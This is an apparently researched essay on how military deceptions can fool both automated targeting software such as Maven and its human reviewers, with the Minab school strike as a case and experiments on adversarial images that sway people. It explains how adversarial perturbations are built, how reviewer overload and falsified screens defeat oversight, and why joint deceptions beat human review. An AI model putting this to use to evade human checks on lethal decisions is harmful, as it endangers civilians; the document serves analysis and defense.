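# Deceptions that fool both automated targeting and its human reviewers

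## How a machine and a human reviewer choose targets

Military deception means causing an enemy to believe something false, or to doubt something true, so that the enemy acts in a way that helps the deceiver. For most of its history it worked on people such as scouts, photo interpreters and staff officers. Over the past decade armed forces have added software that searches images and signals from sensors and proposes possible targets. A person reviews these proposals before a commander approves a strike, so a deception now has to get past both the software and the reviewer. The reviewer catches many tricks that work only on software, such as an odd paint pattern that makes the software mistake a tank for something else. Human review protects much less against deceptions that also convince the reviewer, exploit the reviewer's lack of time, or alter what the reviewer sees on the screen.

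The best-documented system of this kind is the US military's Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began in 2017 by using computers to search drone video. How the system handles a target depends partly on whether anyone knew of the target beforehand. Deliberate targeting deals with known objects, mostly fixed ones such as bases and bridges, while dynamic targeting deals with objects that turn up or move during operations. A student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff divides the general cycle into six phases: objectives, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, execution and assessment. For dynamic targets, doctrine from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) lists shorter steps: find, fix, track, target and engage.

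### From sensor to strike

When a missile launcher on a truck stands at the edge of a wood, a drone's camera records its shape, an infrared sensor its heat, and a radar the echo from its metal, while a distant antenna may pick up the crew's radio. What an object looks like to a given sensor is its signature, and every later step works only from signatures. Sensors produce more video, still pictures, radar returns and emission logs than any staff can look through. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that an officer of the satellite company Maxar said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Software therefore selects the pictures that people look at, and the reviewer, the person who will later check the proposed target, usually sees nothing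 at this stage.

Detection picks out something in the picture that may matter, and classification labels it. A classifier is software that assigns sensor data to a category, such as "tank" or "truck". The common type for images is a convolutional neural network, which passes the picture through layers of small filters whose values are set by training on labeled examples. Early layers respond to edges and texture, later ones respond to combinations such as a row of wheels or a long tube above a cab, and the last layer turns those responses into a score for each category. When a score passes a set threshold, the software reports an object. Lowering the threshold makes the software miss fewer launchers but mistake more logging trucks for them.

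The classifier produces a label and a location. According to CSIS, a Maven user sees the object inside a yellow box in the live satellite or drone feed and can confirm or correct the label. The reviewer is therefore looking at the same image that the classifier processed, with the classifier's label already on it. In the last figures the Pentagon released, which date from 2024 and were reported by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Maven has changed a great deal since then, but the figures explain why a person reviewed its labels.

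Fusion then combines the detection with other data about the same place and time. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed its version of Maven from 179 data sources in 2024, and CSIS's industry contacts say the number has since grown. A cue is any detection, alert, signal or report that draws attention to a possible target. Cues that agree make a real target more probable, but how much more depends on whether they are independent. Suppose that one in ten objects like this one is really a launcher, and that a certain cue appears five times as often with launchers as with anything else. One such cue raises the probability from 10% to about 36%, and a second, independent cue of the same strength raises it to about 74%. If both cues come from the same evidence, such as two reports based on one photograph, the probability stays at about 36%, even though the screen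 lists two sources.

Fusion combines the sensor feeds into one record on a map. A careful reviewer can open the separate feeds, since Maven lets users switch between sensor types within the program. A reviewer can instead read a summary. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, scan and summarize relevant documents inside the system. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. A reviewer who relies on the summary sees only the evidence that the software selected.

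Nomination puts the record on a list of targets to strike. Commanders can have the software generate such lists by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank the entries by strategic importance, as Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) explains. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* puts the capacity at up to 1,000 nominations an hour. Fixed sites often come instead from lists that analysts have compiled over decades, so an entry can be much older than the latest picture of the site. Planners also choose which datasets the recommendations draw on and can set the system to flag old data, as the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* stresses.

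Human reviewers must decide whether the object matches its label, whether it is a lawful target, and whether it is still there. Soldiers call the required degree of confidence positive identification. For dynamic targets, Italy's reservation in NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) places this early, in the "fix" step, before tracking begins. Reviewers have more time for deliberate targets. Military lawyers scrutinize the standing list, and according to Albergotti's sources, reviewers check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looks wrong, they can ask for a computer-vision comparison of older and newer satellite images. Reviewers can validate the target, reject it or request more information.

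Since an American strike hit a school in Minab on the first day of the 2026 war on Iran, Central Command has strengthened this step. Maven now flags inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence, and analysts get more public material about civilian activity near a target, according to Bloomberg reporting that The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* summarizes. The software still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a flag helps only if a person follows it up.

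The commander, or an officer delegated to decide, then approves or refuses the attack. Maven proposes aircraft or batteries that could carry it out, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. By this point attention has mostly shifted from identifying the object to choosing how best to hit it, and the commander normally relies on the reviewer's identification. After the order goes out, the user watches the result through the same kinds of feeds used to find the launcher. The next step is battle damage assessment, which means working out what the weapon hit and how badly. According to Klare, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, so a mistaken assessment can affect the next nominations.

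### Approving and supervising

In this sequence, no attack happens until a person approves it. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), an essay by a former naval intelligence officer, therefore classes Maven as a decision-support system, software that gives people intelligence and planning information. Automated weapons, by contrast, have some ability to select or engage targets themselves. The American Patriot and Israeli Iron Dome air-defense systems have long had fully automatic modes, in which the operator watches and can step in. Some drones in the war in Ukraine find their own targets because jamming cuts the link to the pilot, which may leave nobody able to step in.

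A human who must approve each strike is usually described as "in the loop", and one who supervises a weapon that can fire without approval as "on the loop". The two roles differ in what happens if the human does nothing. If the reviewer of a Maven nomination hesitates, no weapon launches, but an air-defense battery in automatic mode launches its interceptor unless the supervisor stops it. A deceiver therefore needs someone to approve the strike in an approval system, but only needs nobody to intervene in time when the weapon is supervised.

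Haste weakens the distinction between approving each target and only supervising the machine. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn objected that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she told lawmakers (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Her objection seems right, and it matters for deception because a reviewer who approves by habit is in effect only supervising.

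### Maven in the war on Iran

The joint US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, is the largest known use of such a system. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026). Klare reports an April 8 White House count of more than 13,000 targets for US forces alone over 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defense targets. These counts average about 430 and 340 targets a day, both within the range of 300 to 500 that CSIS estimated after three weeks (Al-Monitor, 2026). Maven supported almost all of the US strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, finds only one other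 American or Israeli air campaign with a similar claimed count, the opening days of Israel's war with Hezbollah in September 2024, when Israel announced 1,600 targets in 24 hours.

Use of Maven has spread well beyond that campaign. The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS, and more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

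How long a reviewer had for each Iranian target is not public. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that is the rate at which weapons arrived. Many of the first day's targets probably came from the standing lists, and people could have examined those days or years before. The closest thing to a measurement is a rough estimate made before the war by one senior targeting officer, cited in Wikipedia's *Project Maven*. The officer estimated being able to decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or 45 seconds each instead of two minutes. If that is roughly right, clearing the 1,000 nominations an hour that Sandboxx describes would take about a dozen such officers working without a break.

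Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the windows for review are "exceedingly small". Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* relays an earlier Washington Post report of strain at the preparation stage. In the weeks before the war, planners reportedly added hundreds of new locations to potential target lists, each with large amounts of intelligence attached, some of it years old. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said AI cut processes that took hours or days to seconds. Cooper was describing processing, so his statement does not show that anyone reviewed a target in seconds.

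Software that gathers data for analysts could give reviewers far more time to think, depending on what commanders do with the time it saves. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, says that before such software, analysts spent about 3% of their time analyzing and 97% gathering data. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigor. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to reduce staff, and about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. In Iran, the time saved went at least partly into increasing volume, since CSIS estimates that the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven. Both uses leave reviewers little of the saved time to check targets again.

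### What a deceiver aims at

Writers on military deception, following Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig's work of the early 1980s, distinguish two aims. The first is to make the enemy certain of something false. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies used dummy landing craft, false radio traffic and double agents to persuade German commanders that the main attack would come at the Pas-de-Calais. The second is to make the enemy unsure. An army that visibly prepares to cross a river at four places forces the defender to guard all four or wait. A dummy launcher of the kind seen in Ukraine and Iran serves the first aim when it draws a missile, and the second when the enemy knows that dummies are in use and can no longer trust sightings of real launchers.

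It is easier to confirm a belief the enemy already holds than to change it. American doctrine calls this Magruder's principle, after John B. Magruder, a Confederate general who in 1862 marched a small force back and forth at Yorktown in view of a much larger Union army. The Union commander, George McClellan, already tended to overestimate Confederate numbers, and he began a siege. The Normandy deception worked as well as it did partly because German commanders had expected a landing at the Pas-de-Calais from the start.

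When a machine helps choose targets, the choice depends on more than the commander's expectations. The classifier's training examples determine what a launcher is supposed to look like, and the database records what a site used to be. The yellow box around a possible target gives the reviewer a belief to confirm before they have studied the picture. An enemy who can guess these expectations knows what a deception has to look like to be convincing.

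Deception can enter this process at three points. The first is the evidence. If a deceiver changes what the sensors record or what the reports contain, the classifier and the reviewer examine the same misleading material. The second is the reviewer's time. Enough plausible nominations or alerts can leave too little time for careful inspection, even if each item would fail one. The third is the screen or report the reviewer relies on. Falsifying it generally requires access to the enemy's systems or the sources that feed them, which is hard to get, but the approval will then rest on a false picture even if the sensors recorded the truth and the reviewer is rested, skilled and unhurried.

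## Why human review stops some deceptions and passes others

The case for human review is that people and classifiers make different mistakes. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a classifier get it wrong. To make one from a photograph, an attacker works out how each pixel affects the classifier's score for some wrong category, then shifts every pixel very slightly in the direction that raises that score. Each shift is too small to see, but a million of them together can change the label. Changes of this kind have led a classifier to label a turtle as a rifle. Altering real objects also works, and a few pieces of tape have made driving software swerve into the wrong lane or speed through a stop sign.

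A person looking at the same turtle sees a turtle. In IEEE Spectrum in 2020, David Danks, then a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that he expected armies to meet such attacks, since an enemy has the time and skill to prepare them and controls much of the ground where military machines operate. But because the attacks hardly affect people, Danks thought they would not be destabilizing as long as a human stays in or on the loop, notices that something is wrong and corrects the machine. Alhajjar (2022) gave the same advice in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-linked body in Germany. Alhajjar cites Danks and follows the argument closely, so the two essays amount to one opinion, and neither reports a test on actual reviewers.

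There is still a good argument for this opinion. Defenses inside the software have to anticipate the attack. In adversarial training, which Alhajjar also recommends, engineers train the classifier on altered images with the right labels, such as stop signs with stickers on them, which makes it harder to fool with those alterations and perhaps with similar ones. A human reviewer doesn't need this preparation. Someone who has never heard of adversarial examples will still refuse to approve a strike on a turtle, and an attacker who finds a new pattern that fools next year's classifier will still have to get it past a person. A machine-specific attack is a manipulation that misleads a classifier but that a person looking at the same data would notice. Most known attacks on classifiers are of this kind, though the category isn't sharply defined, since experiments have found altered images that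 slightly sway people too.

### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, pictures began to appear on social media of Russian Ural and KAMAZ military trucks with white zebra stripes or leaf-like swirls over their dark green paint. The patterns covered most of the surface, including the wheels, according to Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*. At the time, Ukrainian drones, some with image-recognition software, were hunting supply vehicles up to 200 kilometers behind the front. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer resemble the classifier's training pictures. "A human can easily detect the disguise," Humphreys added, but developers would have to retrain the classifier for each new pattern.

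No one yet knows how well the paint works against drones, and infrared cameras may not detect it at all. People who saw the photographs online easily recognized military trucks, which supports Humphreys's point about human viewers. Newdick points out that the stripes make a truck far more conspicuous to people than plain green does. The paint is therefore useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, either directly or through a camera.

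That condition seriously limits the argument for human review. The stripes hide a real target, and a reviewer often sees only what the software has flagged. The American-made Hornet drone reportedly lets an operator choose an object, which the software may have flagged, and then completes the attack on its own, so one person could oversee several drones. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defense-innovation program, told RFE/RL that a human always authorizes the strike. But if the classifier misses a striped truck, that person is never asked to authorize a strike on it. The tires that Russian crews have laid on the wings of parked bombers work the same way. A person would recognize a plane with tires on its wings, but Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer-vision models have difficulty identifying one.

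If the software misses 60% of disguised trucks, and the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of those it does flag, then 62% of the trucks escape: the 60% the software missed, plus 5% of the other 40%. Reviewing flagged targets can prevent wrong strikes, but it can only add to the number of missed targets unless someone also watches the unfiltered video.

Danks described several of these limits in the IEEE Spectrum essay. Software sorts much of the incoming intelligence without human supervision. Some sensors now do some of the processing and pass on only what looks unusual, and the original image may no longer exist when a reviewer wants it. Even if it does, there may be no time to look. In Danks's extreme case, people would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they would rely on information that software had helped to assemble, and an adversarial attack could distort that information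 unnoticed.

In all of these cases the reviewer never gets a proper look, but a proper look does not help much against other deceptions. A good dummy missile launcher fools both the classifier and a person because it is the right size and shape and stands where a launcher might stand. Danks's claim does not cover such deceptions, and the essay itself notes that intelligence gathering has always been open to ordinary deception.

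### The chance of a wrong strike

Suppose that the software flags a certain false target with probability *m*, and that a reviewer approves it, once flagged, with probability *h*. If the commander follows the reviewer, the probability of a wrong strike is

*m* × *h*.

The second factor is the rate of false approval, which means a reviewer's acceptance of a proposed target that is not what it seems.

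Two invented cases show how much the risk of a wrong strike depends on whether a deception also fools the reviewers. In the first, a deceiver paints a pattern on the roof of a delivery van, and the classifier reports a missile launcher nine times out of ten (*m* = 0.9). Reviewers see a van and approve the strike only one time in twenty (*h* = 0.05), so the probability of a wrong strike is 0.045. In the second, the deceiver sets up a full-size dummy launcher. It fools the classifier slightly less often (*m* = 0.8), but it also looks real to most reviewers (*h* = 0.7), so the probability of a wrong strike is 0.56, about twelve times as high as for the painted van.

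By the same formula, the deceiver gains more from improving the deception of reviewers than from improving the deception of the classifier. If the pattern on the van made the classifier report a launcher every time, the probability of a wrong strike would rise only from 0.045 to 0.05. If instead the van looked slightly more like a launcher to people, so that reviewers approved one time in ten, the probability would double to 0.09. Human review therefore pushes a competent deceiver away from tricks on the software and toward joint deception, which works on both the classifier and the reviewer.

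When a human only supervises an automatic weapon, *h* becomes the probability that the supervisor fails to intervene in time, which will usually be higher than a reviewer's rate of false approval.

### Why average error rates mislead

An armed force might try to estimate *m* and *h* in advance by testing both checks on a large set of images. If the classifier and the reviewers, working separately, are each wrong on 25.5% of the images, multiplying the two rates gives 0.065, which suggests that both will be wrong on about one image in fifteen.

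That is correct only if the machine's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's. Suppose half the images are easy and each check errs on 1% of them, while each errs on 50% of the hard half. The average error rates are the same as before. But the probability that both checks err is 0.0001 on easy images (0.01 × 0.01), 0.25 on hard images (0.5 × 0.5), and about 0.125 over the whole set, nearly twice the 0.065 calculated from the averages. The difference is the covariance of the two error rates, which measures how far they rise and fall together from one kind of image to another.

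Covariance can also be negative, meaning that images that are hard for the machine tend to be easy for people. Far fewer deceptions then fool both, even with the same averages.

| Which images are hard | One half of the images | The other half | Both checks err |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same ones for both | Machine 1%, reviewer 1% | Machine 50%, reviewer 50% | 12.5% |
| Different ones for each | Machine 50%, reviewer 1% | Machine 1%, reviewer 50% | 0.5% |
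| Unrelated (product of the averages) | 25.5% each | 25.5% each | 6.5% |

The middle row is the case Danks and Humphreys have in mind. Adversarial examples are hard for the classifier and easy for a person, so a reviewer helps more against them than the average error rates imply. The top row describes good dummies, camouflage nets and old records. Here a reviewer who errs on 25.5% of all images errs on about 49% of those the machine got wrong, so the formula should use the second figure as *h*.

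Both checks can fail together more often than the 12.5% in the top row, which assumes that their failures are independent within the hard half. If they fail on exactly the same pictures, both err 25.5% of the time and the reviewer adds no protection. A deceiver also chooses which cases to present. One who presents only hard cases gets past both checks between 25% and 50% of the time, depending on how much the mistakes overlap, regardless of the average error rates in the test report.

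Engineers who design backup systems call this problem common-cause failure. If two pumps each fail once in a hundred demands, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in ten thousand. Pumps that share a power supply, or a basement that floods, fail together more often. The beta-factor model, which is simple and widely used, attributes a fixed fraction of each pump's failures to causes that stop both. If that fraction is a tenth, the pumps fail together about 11 times in ten thousand demands, ten of them from shared causes. Adding a third identical pump in the same basement would barely help, so engineers instead vary the design, power source and location.

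In targeting, a shared error is a mistake that the software and its reviewer both make because they rely on the same misleading evidence. Adding a second reviewer who looks at the same screen does little to prevent it, because the same evidence can mislead that person too. A reviewer who checks the target against material the software did not use gives much better protection, even if they are no more skilled than the first.

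### The Minab school strike

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in the southern town of Minab. The strike appears to have been a shared error, and no published investigation has identified a deceiver.

The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. It had once been inside the base's perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite analysis by Amnesty International indicating that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school also gained its own entrance, a website and active social media accounts. Amnesty International found that boys and girls had lessons there on separate floors.

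The American military's files still listed the site as an IRGC facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes this account, which came from people involved in the military's internal review who spoke to Bloomberg. Just Security traces the mistake to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. Albergotti adds that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared current satellite pictures with older ones. It is unclear whether anyone requested such a comparison. If these accounts are right, the person who checked the recommendation relied on the same outdated entry as the software, so the check added very little.

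The military had better information about the site. Years before the war, an analyst had noticed changes there and written a note about them, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarizes. Those preparing the strike missed the note, and the computer systems involved did not exchange data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said that the targeting platform contained alerts about old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored repeated warnings to verify it again for the sake of "expediency". Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. All of this comes second-hand from anonymous officials, but it suggests that the automated targeting and its human reviewers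 could have caught the error at Minab. The neglected warnings help explain why the site stayed on the target list after a misleading record put it there.

The fullest outside inquiry was by the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel created by the UN Human Rights Council, which reported in September 2026. The mission concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact", according to passages quoted in the World Socialist Web Site's *UN report finds “reasonable grounds” for US war crimes in missile strike* (2026). On the mission's account, the Americans hit the building they aimed at but had misidentified it, rather than aiming at the naval base and missing. The mission also found that the school was clearly identifiable, with no evidence of military use.

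UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and considered that American forces had acted recklessly, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and critics dispute the legal reasoning, including in Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026). Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch (2026) had argued in March that failing to take feasible precautions breaks the laws of war even if nobody meant to hit a school. On that view, the outdated data that led to the strike does not excuse it.

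Counts of the dead differ, and the later ones are mostly lower. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave at least 175 on March 11, and Klare gave more than 170 in May. In late March, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, cited "a reported 168" (OHCHR, *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk*, 2026). The UN mission's report puts the toll at 156 or 157, including 120 to 123 children. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) attributes the lower figure to Minab's prosecutor and the higher to independent investigators. A separate UN communication in July still cited information that at least 168 people had died, though not as a final count.

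Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, notes that the strike has led people to ask why Iran would put a school next to a military facility. This question is the nearest thing to a suggestion that Iran planned a deception. It is a fair question about Iranian precautions, but it isn't evidence of deception, because the school had its own wall, entrance and website and was not disguised as part of a base.

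The role of AI in the strike is disputed, partly because people mean different things by "AI". Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site. Albergotti's sources blame people for the strike, not the software. According to the Asser Institute, The New York Times reported that the attack did not necessarily involve the Maven tools that run on Anthropic's Claude. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that a human had made the final call, though this was his opinion and not a finding. These statements can all be true. Maven could have recommended the school only because a human-maintained database labeled it a military site, with no language model involved and a person approving the result. It is unknown whether the recommendation made that person less likely to check. More than 120 House Democrats asked the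 Pentagon on March 12 whether Maven had identified the school as a target, and Central Command declined to discuss AI while the inquiry was open.

The Pentagon had not published that inquiry as of October 23, according to EconoTimes. A general from outside the chain of command led it. Lawfare quotes an unnamed official who told NPR that the inquiry would determine "not if this happened, but how this mistake happened". According to Egypt Independent (2026), members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since. In May, Admiral Cooper conceded only that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July and again in October, when Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November midterm elections. Outsiders still do not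 know whether the person who approved the target had seen the alerts about old data or any recent picture of the building.

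## Images that mislead both people and classifiers

Since 2018, psychologists and computer scientists have tested several thousand people and found that some image alterations that confuse classifiers also sway human judgment, mostly by a little but in one set of experiments by a lot. The case for human review depends on the assumption that almost no such alteration, such as painting zebra stripes on a truck, will confuse a person. The participants were mainly sorting animals and household objects on a computer screen, so the results bear on target reviewers only indirectly.

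### Why an alteration might reach people

An attacker usually designs an adversarial example using a classifier whose inner workings are known. The example often fools other classifiers too, even ones with a different design or different training pictures, and researchers call this transfer. An attack on people has to rely on transfer because nobody can inspect a brain the way an attacker inspects a classifier.

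An alteration that fools only one classifier may exploit an accident of that classifier's training, but one that fools ten is less likely to, because the ten probably don't share the same accidents. Their training photographs all came from the same world, in which cats tend to have certain outlines and textures and dogs have others. An alteration that makes all ten label a cat as a dog has therefore probably added something typical of dogs. People learned to tell cats from dogs in the same world, so the addition may sway them as well.

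In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered a photograph of a cat to fool image classifiers. As they increased the number of classifiers the alteration had to fool from one to ten, the cat looked more and more like a dog. They had picked a cat that already looked slightly like a dog, so the picture only illustrates the idea that one alteration can mislead both people and classifiers. They tested that idea in a separate experiment.

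### Short and long looks

For that experiment the team used ten convolutional neural networks and put a filter in front of each that blurred the edges of the picture and kept the center sharp, roughly as the eye does. This kept the attack from relying on detail that people can't see. The alterations changed each pixel by up to 32 brightness levels out of 255, which is noticeable but, in the team's judgment, doesn't change what a picture shows.

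The 38 participants sat 61 centimeters from a screen in a dim room. A picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a burst of black-and-white noise that cut short visual processing. Participants then had just over two seconds to press one of two buttons: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage.

Any smudge makes a picture harder to recognize, so the team also showed pictures in which only the alteration was turned upside down, which hardly affects classifiers. People made more mistakes when the alteration was the right way up. In another test, neither available answer was correct. For example, people saw an airplane altered toward "dog" but could answer only "cat" or "dog". For all three pairs of categories, they picked the answer the attacker wanted more often than chance, so the alteration influenced which answer they chose as well as making the picture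 harder to recognize.

The effect on people was small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which appears to report the same data, puts the rise in errors over the upside-down version at 4 to 9 percentage points. The attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time on two classifiers that Elsayed's team had not used to design them.

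Even at the 45 seconds per target that one officer estimated for Maven, a reviewer has about 700 times as long as 63 milliseconds. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that people with no time limit were generally not fooled, but they did not test this thoroughly. For one spider that people often mistook for a snake, they relied on an email survey of 13 participants. Veerabadran and colleagues later gave 50 people unlimited time to view altered images of cats and dogs. They got 13.5% wrong, compared with 8.9% when the alteration was upside down. That gap is within the range found for brief glimpses. The team acknowledges that strong alterations may work partly by covering the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, but the errors would help a deceiver either way. No one has shown that reviewers' false approvals would rise in the same proportion, but if they did, wrong strikes would increase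 by about half.

The main experiments in the 2023 paper used much fainter alterations, of 2 to 16 brightness levels, and again set no time limit. Participants saw two nearly identical copies of one picture, such as an omelet. The team had altered one copy toward "cat" and the other toward something else, and asked which looked more like a cat. Because both copies plainly showed an omelet, participants could not choose based on the object itself, so the test could detect even a very weak influence from the alterations. Each of three such experiments had nearly 400 participants. On average, they agreed with the classifiers about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With the faintest alteration in this version of the test, they agreed 52% of the time, while a neural network that had not been used to design the alterations agreed 85.3% of the time.

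Even with the strongest of these alterations, people made relatively few mistakes when the team asked them to say what a single picture showed. A reviewer's job is much closer to this task than to choosing which of two omelet pictures looks more like a cat. A faint alteration might sway someone who is already torn between two labels, but it probably won't make an obvious delivery van look like a missile launcher.

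### Hardened classifiers

The largest effects on people come from classifiers that engineers have hardened through adversarial training. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used hardened and ordinary classifiers to design alterations to photographs of animals. They showed each picture for 200 milliseconds to some of their 119 online participants, who chose from nine categories such as dog, frog and crab. The strongest alterations in the main comparison work out at roughly 20 brightness levels per pixel, so they were not obviously larger than those in the 2018 experiment.

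Alterations designed with a hardened classifier made people name a different animal about 90% of the time, while those designed with an ordinary classifier had almost no effect on people. When the team aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on an extremely short glimpse. The team did not report results for the much longer looks that a reviewer can take.

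Ordinary classifiers react to faint patterns that mean nothing to people. Hardening removes much of that sensitivity, so an attacker has to change more meaningful features, such as outlines and textures, which people also use. This complicates the usual advice to harden classifiers and keep a human in the loop. Hardening should stop many machine-specific attacks, but the attacks that still work are more likely to fool the human reviewer too.

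Arguably, these people were not fooled, because a picture in which most viewers see a bird is a picture of a bird, even if it used to show a dog. This makes no difference for targeting, which depends on what was in front of the camera. But the experimenters could change every pixel of the recorded picture. An enemy would need access to the video feed to do the same, and someone painting a truck has far less control.

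The technique can also help people. *L-WISE* (2024) used a hardened classifier to choose and enhance training pictures for novices, who then classified unaltered pictures more accurately after less time in training. The same method might help new image analysts, although the experiment did not involve military pictures.

### Newer experiments

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an attack that changes images by at most 8 brightness levels to fool an unusually robust classifier. Some of the images that fooled it also misled people, and viewers overwhelmingly mistook an altered house for a road. The finding is preliminary, and the images were only 32 pixels wide. People may be easier to mislead at that size, which would matter for a truck that fills a small corner of a drone's picture.

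The most important limit comes from Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that pairs of hardened classifiers labeled differently. For example, one classifier might confidently label a picture a garbage truck while the other labeled it a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, and ten of them judged each picture. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time, from 48.6% to 51.3%. The other participants' majority choice matched a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time.

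The figure of one half is less damning than it sounds, because the two classifiers always disagreed. Anyone who agreed with one disagreed with the other, so the average had to be 50%. The experiment could still have found a classifier that usually agreed with people, but none did, even on pictures where all ten viewers gave the same answer. A fairer measure of the gap between classifiers and people comes from 17 other hardened classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

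This fits the earlier results better than it appears to. Hardening teaches a classifier to behave sensibly on images close to ordinary photographs. Gaziv and colleagues made limited changes to photographs, while the generator in the 2026 experiment could produce pictures much further from anything in the training set. On such pictures, a hardened classifier can still be confidently wrong in ways that people are not. Among the 17 extra classifiers, those that resisted attacks better were no closer to human judgment. A reviewer therefore still adds something to a hardened classifier, but an armed force can't tell how much from the classifier's robustness score.

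People mostly agree with each other, so a second reviewer will often add little unless the picture is ambiguous. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated handwritten digits that lay on the border between two categories for classifiers, such as 3 and 7. They analyzed 246 people's answers to nearly 20,000 of these images and found that more than half divided opinion. A second reviewer of such a picture may well disagree with the first and prompt a closer look.

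Wei and colleagues also tried to exploit the differences between people. They had 18 participants classify about 500 digits each, adjusted a model to each person's answers, and then made new images meant to lead two people to different answers. Among the images that a pair classified differently, the share that divided them as intended rose by about 12%. An enemy is unlikely to get hundreds of answers from a particular target reviewer, and the gain would be modest even then.

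### Guessing what the machine saw

A reviewer who isn't fooled may still work out what fooled the software. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments with 1,800 people recruited online. In most, they showed people strange images that a classifier had labeled as familiar objects and asked them to guess the label. Given the classifier's label and a random one, people picked the classifier's 74% of the time. In another experiment, they asked only "What is this?" and offered 48 labels, and 90% of participants agreed with the classifier more often than chance.

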